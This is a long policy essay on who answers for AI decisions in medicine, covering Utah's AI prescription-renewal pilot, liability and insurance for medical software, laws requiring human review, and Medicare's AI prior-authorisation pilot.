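In the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, Parsons and Rodman give the most direct argument for keeping a person on each decision. They grant that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases, so they focus on treatment, which requires choosing the risks a particular patient should accept. Many patients have several illnesses, or want something other than what the clinical trials measured. Good doctors therefore often depart from the textbook answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation", as UVA Research News quotes them. On this view, the clinician's lasting role is to take responsibility for the risk of acting under uncertainty.

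They add that ownership is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in how it turns out. A doctor who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day doesn't meet this condition, and neither does one who lets refills go out under their name without seeing them. A hospital that accepts the argument has to pay for the time doctors need to think about each case, as well as for their signatures. At five minutes a case, 10,000 prescription renewals would take about 830 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work.

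Parsons and Rodman think that having a stake in the outcome improves the decision itself. They argue that a doctor who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and that one who expects to see the patient again also considers which choice would preserve the relationship if things go badly. Researchers could test these claims, for example by comparing the choices of doctors who will see the patient again with those of doctors who won't.

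Having something to lose can also make a doctor's decisions worse, because what is safest for the doctor may not be best for the patient. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults read about a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. When the case involved no AI, 56% sided with the patient suing the radiologist, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to go along with the AI's flags even when they look wrong. The figure fell to 49% when participants were told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, so telling courts how often the AI is wrong may remove much of this pressure.

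A second experiment gives some unexpected support to Parsons and Rodman's condition. About 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. People apparently blame a doctor less for a mistake if the doctor first assessed the case without the AI.

The American Medical Association's position is less strict than its public statements suggest. Its chief executive told Owens that "physicians have to be in the loop". *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the framework the association published that month, lists five enduring responsibilities of physicians: preserving trust, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in practice, overseeing the use of technology, and training the next generation. It says patients will continue to rely on physicians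 for "accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. But it also says that the aim is not to preserve every task, and that physicians should apply their judgment and accountability where these create the most value.

A hospital could follow that framework by having physicians choose the software, set its limits and investigate its failures, even if no physician reviewed most refills. The framework gives physicians a lasting role in the organisation, but it doesn't establish that each decision needs a physician. The association represents doctors and so has an interest in the answer, though this matters less because the framework concedes so much.

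### The responsibility gap

The older worry is that nobody can fairly answer for what a learning machine does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that sets out what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as the manual says, the operator answers for the result, and if it doesn't, the maker does.

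A machine that learns after it leaves the factory breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which ground is safe to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there. The programmer wrote a sound learning algorithm and couldn't have known what the vehicle would learn on Mars. Matthias argues that holding anyone responsible would be unjust, since nobody had enough control over that action. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

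Matthias considers whether having an expert check each decision would close the responsibility gap for software that looks for lung cancer cells. He rejects the idea in a footnote because the software was meant for places with no expert, and if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. That argument held for a rural clinic in 2004, but it is weaker now. The services in Utah can employ doctors, and the state requires them to. Whether a doctor should check each decision now depends on the costs and benefits.

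The argument also combines moral and legal responsibility, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Blame may require control over the particular act, but someone can owe compensation without that control. An employer, for example, usually has to pay for harm its employees negligently cause at work, even if it did nothing wrong. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. The woman with kidney disease could therefore receive compensation even if nobody deserves blame.

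People can also control a system without controlling each of its decisions. Doctronic can't predict every answer its software gives, but it chooses which drugs the software handles, how readily the software escalates, and when to switch it off. A company that removes its last reviewer without adequate evidence makes an ordinary human decision and can deserve blame for it. Some philosophers go further and argue that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few, since developers, managers, buyers and regulators all contribute to any harm it causes. That would make blame easier to justify but harder to apply, because each of them can blame the others.

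### People who take the blame for systems they barely control

When a person does work closely with the machine, that person may be held responsible too readily. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the system and the people who designed and ran it, at the operator's expense.

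One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early newspaper headlines blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, which Elish doesn't deny, but engineers had designed the misleading control room, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filter that clogged that morning.

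Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The later legal outcomes show how two functions of accountability, compensation and punishment, can fall to different parties. Uber settled with members of the victim's family within weeks, and prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she wasn't merely a scapegoat. They also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages.

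Medical software creates milder versions of this problem every day. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and writes the notes, which hospitals and regulators call a draft until a clinician approves them. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (2026), an analysis of official guidance on these tools, describes that label as a way to shift risk. One English hospital trust tells patients that clinicians will "always review the notes". This reassures patients that the record is safe, but it leaves clinicians professionally liable for the software's errors, whether or not they had time to check the notes.

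*Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* reports interviews with 20 people, three of whom worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI's recommendation. One of the three, a family doctor, would be comfortable with the AI deciding only if the technology company accepted liability. Two other interviewees expected AI to help them legally by documenting the reasons for their decisions.

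Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, extends the criticism to the rules that require human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies. Many rely on an official to catch the algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people generally can't do this well. Green argues that the rules therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed tool, and let the agency and the vendor avoid answering for it.

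Green would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could go ahead. Applying this in Utah would mean testing whether doctors catch planted errors before counting their review as a safeguard. It would also shift much of the burden from reviewers to the people who decided to rely on them.

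Elish and Green together make a strong case against relying on a doctor's signature for accountability. A doctor who signs without real review gives the patient someone to blame but doesn't improve the care. Their arguments don't apply to the doctor Parsons and Rodman describe, who has the time, information and authority to decide.

### Companies that already answer for their machines

The simplest reply to the responsibility gap is that companies can answer for software as they answer for employees. A hospital pays when one of its nurses is negligent. Under international treaty, an airline owes compensation up to a limit when a passenger dies in an accident on board, without the family having to prove fault.

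In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel, and it argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal replied that this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

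The tribunal held the company liable even though no employee had handled the exchange. But this was an easy case because Moffatt had a screenshot, the loss was a known sum of money, and the policy that contradicted the chatbot was on the same website. The woman in Utah would have to show that a careful prescriber would have refused the refill, and that the tablets rather than her disease caused the damage. Moffatt also got compensation without much of an explanation, since the airline didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked.

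Some makers of medical AI have accepted liability in advance. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnostic performance. Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company, and colleagues argued in 2020 that makers of autonomous AI should accept liability whenever a clinic uses the product properly and for its approved purpose. Since 2019, American Medical Association policy has held that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry suitable insurance.

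This works well partly because the task is narrow. The system checks for one disease in an image taken to a set standard, so both sides can usually tell whether it was wrong. The promise also doesn't cover a clinic that takes poor photographs or fails to refer the patient. The maker of a chatbot that discusses any symptom would have far more to insure, and could much more easily argue that the user had misused it.

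Removing the doctor can make an AI developer easier to sue. Under US law, a drug maker can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor, who is called a *learned intermediary*. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the same rule may protect an AI developer whose software advises a doctor. If the software advises the patient directly, there is no intermediary, so the protection disappears. Courts haven't settled which kind of claim would then apply. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal court allowed claims that treated a chatbot as a defective product, despite disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The case was settled before any appeal.

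Having a doctor on each case can therefore move liability away from the company best placed to fix the software. According to an article on medical robots from Brookings, a US think tank, AI and robotics markets are too concentrated for doctors who get sued to win better products by pressing their suppliers, as defenders of this arrangement usually argue they will. If a hospital has only two suppliers to choose from, its doctors have little influence over either.

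Regulators can also sanction a company without identifying a culpable employee. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, it took away a permission the company valued and stopped the behaviour at once. Licensing medical software could give a medical regulator the same power, especially with the central oversight and surveillance that *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) proposes. Unlike suspending one doctor, suspending the software's licence would stop every copy of it. It would also cut off every patient who depended on the service, which might make a regulator slow to act.

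### Whether liability gives a company enough of a stake

Software has nothing to lose from a bad decision, but an owner who had to pay for all the harm the software caused would have a financial reason to hand a case to a doctor whenever that is the better choice under the cost rule.

In practice the owner pays for only part of the harm. Let f be the share of the harm that comes back to the company as a cost, whether the software or one of the company's doctors made the mistake. The rule for handing over a case then becomes

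> e_m > e_h + c/(f·L)

In the prescription example, a doctor's review costs $20 (c), a mistake costs $1,000 (L), and doctors get 3% of requests wrong (e_h). If the company pays for all the harm, it should hand doctors the requests on which the software's error rate is above 5%. If it pays for a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises to 23%. The 800 awkward requests, on which the software is wrong 6% of the time, then stay with the software. Patients suffer 24 more mistakes, costing $24,000, while the company saves $16,000 on doctors and pays only $2,400 more in damages.

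The real share could be even lower. A 1991 study of New York hospitals by Localio and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. If f were 2%, the threshold would be 103%, so a company that cared only about damages would never consult a doctor.

The low risk of being sued is a good reason to doubt that liability alone can replace a conscientious professional. Doctors face the same low risk, but most also care about their patients and about keeping their licence. A company has its reputation to protect, but that helps only when patients learn about mistakes.

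Audits could restore the incentive without assigning a person to each case. If outside reviewers checked a random tenth of decisions, and the company paid ten times the harm for each mistake they found, its expected cost would equal the full harm. Utah already plans to have doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals in the pilot's third phase. For this to work as an incentive, the state would need to employ the reviewers and set penalties at 10 to 20 times the harm, or higher if reviewers miss mistakes. The company would also have to be able to pay the penalties, and they would have to be large enough to matter to it. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias argued that the gap will stay open unless society takes on the largest technology firms, along with wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

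### The doctor's name on a Utah refill

Every prescription refill issued by AI in Utah goes out under a physician's licence. In its FAQ, the Utah Office of AI Policy describes this as putting "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and adds that the state has not changed its licensing standards for these professionals.

In their agreement with Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division list the rules they won't enforce. The division won't take action for unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic doctor who is only the named prescriber on a prescription renewal and deals with neither the patient nor another provider. Once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance, this could describe the doctor named on most of them.

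The exemption is defensible, because disciplining a doctor for a decision the doctor never saw would create the crumple zone that Elish warns about. But it also means that the name isn't evidence of professional accountability and does very little to enable sanctions. The name gives the pharmacist someone to call and may give the patient someone to sue, because the agreement leaves civil claims intact.

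Doctronic is also protected, because Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company while it keeps to the contract (Mello, 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*). The state's main remaining sanction is therefore to end the agreement. When medical board members asked for a suspension, the Utah Department of Commerce reminded them that the board, which would normally judge a doctor's conduct, only advises. In some newer Utah pilots, which let AI diagnose acne or treat patients with exercises, the sanction is more automatic because a severe injury must lead to an immediate return to full human review.

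The officials who decide when doctors stop checking refills have little money at stake, because Doctronic agreed to protect both state offices from any claims, losses or expenses arising from the pilot. Regulators normally want such a term, but it leaves political embarrassment and professional duty as the main pressures on the people making the most important decision.

Patients' prospects for compensation have improved since the launch. Stanford Law School noted in its March 2026 summary of Mello's article (2026) that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The state later told the medical board that it had updated the terms "to clarify liability", according to slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. The state now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

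The requirements for explaining a decision are less complete. Doctronic has to log every decision point and report complaints and known injuries to the state each month. But the agreement also exempts its software from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients, so an investigator may be able to reconstruct a decision that the patient can't. The slides mention improved requirements for health records, which may narrow the difference. Another set of slides, from the State of Utah, lists the lack of any standard way to report near misses as a gap in regulation. Without such reports, nobody has to explain a mistake unless it hurts someone.

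Utah's draft law of November 2026, as Nonalgorithmic summarises it, would treat whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician's review as a health care provider and let patients sue them for malpractice. This would include the developer and anyone with the practical ability to deploy, configure, constrain or disable the system. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, so they could no longer defeat a claim by blaming each other. No pilot agreement could waive malpractice liability.

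The draft answers Matthias by basing responsibility on control of the system instead of control of the particular decision. It would also protect doctors who act on a wrong output by presuming that they met the standard of care, unless something in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. This makes doctors less of a crumple zone, but it also gives them less of a stake in checking the AI's work, which is what Parsons and Rodman think makes the doctor's role worth keeping.

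### What insurers will cover

A company can keep a promise to pay only if it has the money. Before enrolling a patient, companies in Utah's pilots must either self-insure or hold malpractice cover that explicitly includes risks from AI decisions. Applicants must submit the insurance policy and customer agreement for review, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The Doctronic agreement of October 2025 requires adequate financial resources but doesn't mention insurance in its main terms, so the insurance requirement may come from a later amendment or a separate document. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that the pilot's malpractice cover may influence how later regulators and courts assign responsibility.

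Insurers are still working out what to charge. In Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025), an executive at The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, says some insurers are adding special terms or separate AI cover for practices that rely heavily on AI tools. Medical Protection's *New policy* (2025) announced new underwriting rules for doctors who use AI and robotics. Outside medicine, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI.

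The difficulty is partly a lack of evidence. Suppose a serious mistake costs $300,000 on average. If one renewal in 100,000 leads to such a mistake, cover costs at least $3 per renewal, which is most of Doctronic's $4 fee. But 250 patients without a serious mistake would rule out only rates above 1.2%, and at that rate cover would cost $3,600 per renewal. An insurer with only the pilot's results couldn't tell which price was closer to right. Insurers can price doctors' cover more easily because they have decades of claims data.

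Software also concentrates the risk. If 1,000 doctors each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 million claim, their insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will hardly ever see more than 20. If one program treats the same patients and has a 1% chance per year of a fault that injures 1,000 of them, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one.

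A new company that insures itself may go bankrupt in a year of heavy claims. Adding a doctor's name to each refill wouldn't help much, since a typical US malpractice policy pays at most $1 million per claim and $3 million per year. A minimum level of cover that rises with the number of people the software treats would protect patients better, as would a fund that all such companies pay into. If insurers refuse to sell that cover at a price the service can afford, that is evidence that nobody yet knows the software is safe enough to run alone.

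### Where accountability needs a person on the case

The need to compensate people harmed by a decision is no reason to keep a person on each one, as long as a solvent party owes the money. Sanctions require an authority that can stop the system, and identifiable people in the company who lose something if they deploy it recklessly. Explaining a mistake afterwards requires good records and an investigator. These are reasons to have a responsible party, and a law that names one in advance would serve patients better than a signature on each prescription refill.

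The argument from having something at stake goes further, but only for some decisions. It is strongest where reasonable people would choose differently, such as whether a frail patient should have a risky operation. The patient may want to hear reasons before agreeing, and from someone who will still be there if the operation goes badly. The argument is weak for an unchanged dose of a familiar drug, where a doctor has little to weigh. Parsons and Rodman's argument therefore fits deferral better than sign-off. Under deferral, a clinic would send the contested choices to a doctor with time to think about them and let the software handle the rest.

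Even for contested choices, the patient has more at stake than the doctor. Supporters of keeping a doctor involved would therefore have to show that a doctor with a stake helps patients choose better than good software does, by enough to outweigh any mistakes the doctor adds.

Whatever such a comparison finds, some patients will want a human to answer to them. A service can respect this by letting anyone ask for a doctor, as the Utah pilots do. It then needs enough doctors for the patients who ask, which may be far fewer than it would need if a doctor handled every decision.

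## Laws that require a human decision

In the United States outside Utah, the law would probably stop a clinic from letting software handle ordinary prescription renewals while its doctors decide only the contested cases, no matter how accurate the software was. Other laws require much less, and a company can comply with some of them while its software makes nearly every decision.

| What the law demands | Example | Key words | Applies from |
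| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A licensed person must decide | California's law on health insurers (SB 1120) | "only by a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional" | January 2025 |
| A person must be able to oversee the system | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| The person affected may ask for human review | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | "the right to obtain human intervention" | May 2018 |
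| A customer may reach a person | EU directive on financial services sold at a distance | "request and obtain human intervention" | June 2026 |

California's law amounts to sign-off, since a licensed professional must decide before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. The AI Act requires someone who can watch the system and interrupt it. The GDPR gives people a right to human review only if they ask for it, so a bank needs few reviewers if few applicants ask. The directive on financial services lets a customer using a chatbot speak to a human before signing a contract, but that human may have no power over the decision.

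### Oversight and review in Europe

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Their makers must design them so that the person overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve individual decisions. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border agencies can be exempt from this two-person check.

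Companies don't have to comply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products, such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

Until then, Europeans rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect someone about as seriously, such as the refusal of an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

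Regulators and courts have made Article 22 harder to avoid. The EU's data protection authorities hold that a decision is still automated if the human reviewer simply approves every score. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still cover a refusal issued by a doctor who almost always follows the software's recommendation.

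In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million under these rules. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's software had suspended drivers flagged for possible fraud or low ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The authority objected that Uber had not provided adequate human review or properly informed drivers, so Uber could have broken the law even if every deactivation was justified. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that Uber has appealed.

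The United Kingdom loosened its version on February 5, 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in UK law. The new articles permit significant automated decisions as long as the company provides safeguards, such as a way to contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. A British bank can therefore use software alone to refuse a loan, but a service that renews prescriptions would usually need the patient's explicit consent.

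The EU may also relax its limits on automated decisions, though to a lesser extent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EU governments agreed their position on the wider package on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing article applies for now.

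### Prescribing, insurance and therapy in the United States

US federal law requires a prescription from "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", and the states decide who gets a licence. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements for its pilot, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends on decisions that officials could reverse without a new law.

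Several states, including California, require a person to make the decision when insurance is refused. A 2025 Texas law bars reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to individually review each refusal made on medical grounds and to use independent judgment. The Texas wording is stricter in one way, because a reviewer who relies mostly on a score may have let the software make part of the decision.

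Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025. A licensed therapist there can use AI for paperwork but can't let it "make independent therapeutic decisions" or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The therapist must review and approve any treatment plan the AI drafts. Nevada passed similar restrictions the same year. Utah instead allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to tell users that they aren't human.

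Under the Illinois law, a chatbot therapy service would be illegal even if the chatbot handled easy conversations well and passed every difficult one to a therapist.

### Bills that would let software decide

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if it is authorised by the state and approved or cleared by the FDA. Bressman, Shachar and Stern cite the bill in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), where they argue that a licence would suit general-purpose medical AI better than device rules, which regulators have applied mostly to narrow tools. The bill had not become law by July 2026, when the Associated Press described federal law as still ruling out AI prescribing. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

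Governments can also grant exceptions through *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies try out new services under supervision and sometimes without the usual rules. Utah's pilots are one example. EU countries must set up AI sandboxes too, but VdA reports that the July amendment moved their deadline to August 2, 2027.

*The AI Medical Services Act*, a model bill from the Cicero Institute, would make autonomous medical AI an ordinary licensed service. It has no legal force unless a state legislature passes a version of it. The institute is a Texas think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale.

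Under the bill, a company would start with a provisional licence for up to two years. At the highest level of autonomy, its software could diagnose patients and prescribe drugs other than controlled substances without a human supervising each case. If the licensing board missed its deadline, usually 90 days, the company would automatically get a temporary licence after swearing that it met the minimum requirements.

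The bill would make new restrictions difficult to pass. The board would have 11 members, only one of whom has to be a physician, and any rule that materially restricted what the AI may do would need a two-thirds majority, or eight votes. Four seats are for experts in fields such as health technology, AI and patient safety, and those four members could block any such rule by themselves.

Patients would also have a weaker right to human review when the software is more autonomous. If a clinician supervises the AI, the patient can request a human review of its decision, possibly at extra cost. Otherwise, the company only has to tell the patient that they may seek care from a human elsewhere. That does little for patients in towns with no doctor, the people the bill's supporters most want to reach.

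### Medicare's pilot in six states

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people who are disabled or at least 65, traditionally paid for most procedures without approving them first. In January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) changed this for 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. For these services, doctors there must now either request approval in advance or have their claims reviewed before payment. Private companies use AI to assess the requests.

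The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, wants software to approve requests automatically wherever possible. But refusals "cannot be performed solely by technology", according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A licensed clinician has to review each one. A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. Doctors and patients can appeal a denied claim.

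Requiring a person only for refusals makes sense if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. But CMS also justifies the pilot as protection against unnecessary and possibly dangerous procedures, and nobody has to review a request the software wrongly approves.

KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* describes the first months. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer, drove 2½ hours to a clinic for his usual back injection, learned that he now needed approval, and had to make the trip again. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewers still refused the procedure, citing numbness. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal that discussed the middle of the back.

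Doctors suspect that AI made these mistakes. Jeremy Friese, whose company Humata Health handles Oklahoma's requests, said he hadn't heard of any such AI errors. But if a clinician reviewed these refusals, as the rules require, the clinician missed mistakes that a look at the file should have revealed.

The University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers to prior authorization requests, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell, although the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had set a target of three days. Nearly 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes internal records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. In one case, the company had not answered after 83 days.

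According to EFF, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Washington's contractor, Virtix, refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate could mean that reviewers were too strict, or that doctors were requesting many unnecessary procedures, as CMS expected. Independent clinicians would have to judge a sample of the refused requests to tell which.

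Abe Sutton, who heads the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, told KFF Health News that it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care" and that the companies were clearing a backlog of payments. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes earlier letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies about problems such as missing decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". Two companies replied that the problems came largely from a rushed start, and one said the problems hadn't affected its clinical reviews. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

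The way CMS pays the companies makes their clinicians less independent. When a company refuses a request, it earns a share of what Medicare saves. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards, including audits, lower pay for inaccurate decisions and no payment for a refusal that a patient or doctor successfully appeals. But EFF found that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%.

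Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands, and 1,000 of its refusals stand. It then wrongly refuses 200 more requests, and its low score cuts all its payments by 10%. The company still earns more than before if at least 112 of the 200 wrongful refusals stand. CMS could end its contract, but the pay cut alone wouldn't deter it.

The pilot is still running. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. The current stopgap funding law expires on December 11, 2026, and opponents could try to add a funding ban to the next funding law.

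### How a required reviewer becomes a formality

Few of these laws set a minimum time for a review. In the prescription example, reviewing all 10,000 requests costs $200,000 if doctors spend five minutes on each, and less than $7,000 if they spend ten seconds. Either way, the clinic can truthfully tell a regulator that a doctor approved every renewal.

Human reviews can be very short. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a medical file in that time, whether or not the refusals were justified. Software had picked out the requests, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process covered common, inexpensive tests that patients had already had.

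Appeals also indicate how well required reviews work. In Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, a physician or other qualified professional already has to review any refusal made on medical grounds. The health-policy organisation KFF found that insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 82% of those.

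The 82% can't be applied to all refusals, because people probably appeal the strongest cases and often add missing documents. But nearly a tenth of all refusals were successfully appealed. The figures don't show how often software was involved, so they are evidence only about the human review requirement.

A law can also keep a person in a post after the work has gone. Arkansas laws of 1907 and 1913 required many trains to carry a fireman, whose original job was to tend the boiler. Diesel locomotives don't need a fireman for that, but when railway companies challenged the laws, the US Supreme Court upheld them in 1968. The firemen's union argued that a second person in the cab still made trains safer. The court left it to the legislature to weigh that benefit against the cost.

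Laws that require a doctor or therapist could last however good the software gets, because they name a profession instead of a standard of accuracy. They can also prevent researchers from collecting the evidence needed to change them, since no one can measure how well software does alone with real patients if the law forbids it to act alone. This is a strong argument for regulatory sandboxes, if someone independent measures the results.

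### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Some supporters of these laws would keep them even if software made fewer mistakes than people. One reason is dignity. The idea is older than modern AI, since a French law of 1978 barred courts from judging a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to judgment themselves. Software doesn't meet that condition because it can't stand trial, as a judge could.

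This argument is strongest where a decision condemns someone or takes away their livelihood, such as imposing a criminal sentence or closing a driver's account. It is weak for a routine prescription refill, where no one is judging the patient. A reviewer who spends only a second on a case also shows the person little respect. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may serve people better.

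A more practical reason is that people need to be able to contest wrong decisions. To do that, they need to know why the decision was made and to reach a decision-maker who can accept a reason the system's designers didn't foresee. EU law supports the need for an explanation. Rijo describes a 2025 ruling that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and can't refuse simply by calling them a trade secret.

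A right to contest decisions requires far fewer human reviewers than sign-off does. If patients contest 2% of 10,000 automated decisions, doctors have to review 200 cases. But many people with good grounds probably never object. Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors appealed only about 12% of refusals, even though most appeals succeeded. Supporters of a human appeal also have to explain why a different AI system couldn't hear it. A second system might share the first one's errors, but that is a concern about accuracy, which researchers can test.

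The third reason is democratic control. A government that acts through thousands of officials depends on their cooperation, and some of them may notice that an order is unlawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts from averaged tax data and dropped most of the checks that staff had made. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people before abandoning the method. Requiring staff to check each debt might have slowed this down, though officials who warned their superiors about the scheme were ignored.

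Control over the rules may matter more than having a person review each case. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the notice creating the Medicare pilot to Congress before it took effect. Careful review of every refusal by clinicians would not have corrected the failure to submit the notice.

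### Cost, delay and the protection of incumbents

The Cicero Institute calls shortages of doctors and long waits "present harms, not hypothetical ones". Requiring a doctor's review can make both worse, since doctors who spend time approving good decisions have less time for patients. The delays in the Medicare pilot are only partly evidence for this, because unfinished software and missing procedures caused much of the delay, and the pilot required approval that most of the services it covered hadn't needed before.

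People who lobby for a law requiring a human decision may also earn their living from it. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the state's therapy law, which reserves work for the association's members. The association may be right about the danger to patients, but legislators should ask for evidence that doesn't come from the profession. They should be equally careful with the other side, because technology investors would gain from the Cicero Institute's bill.

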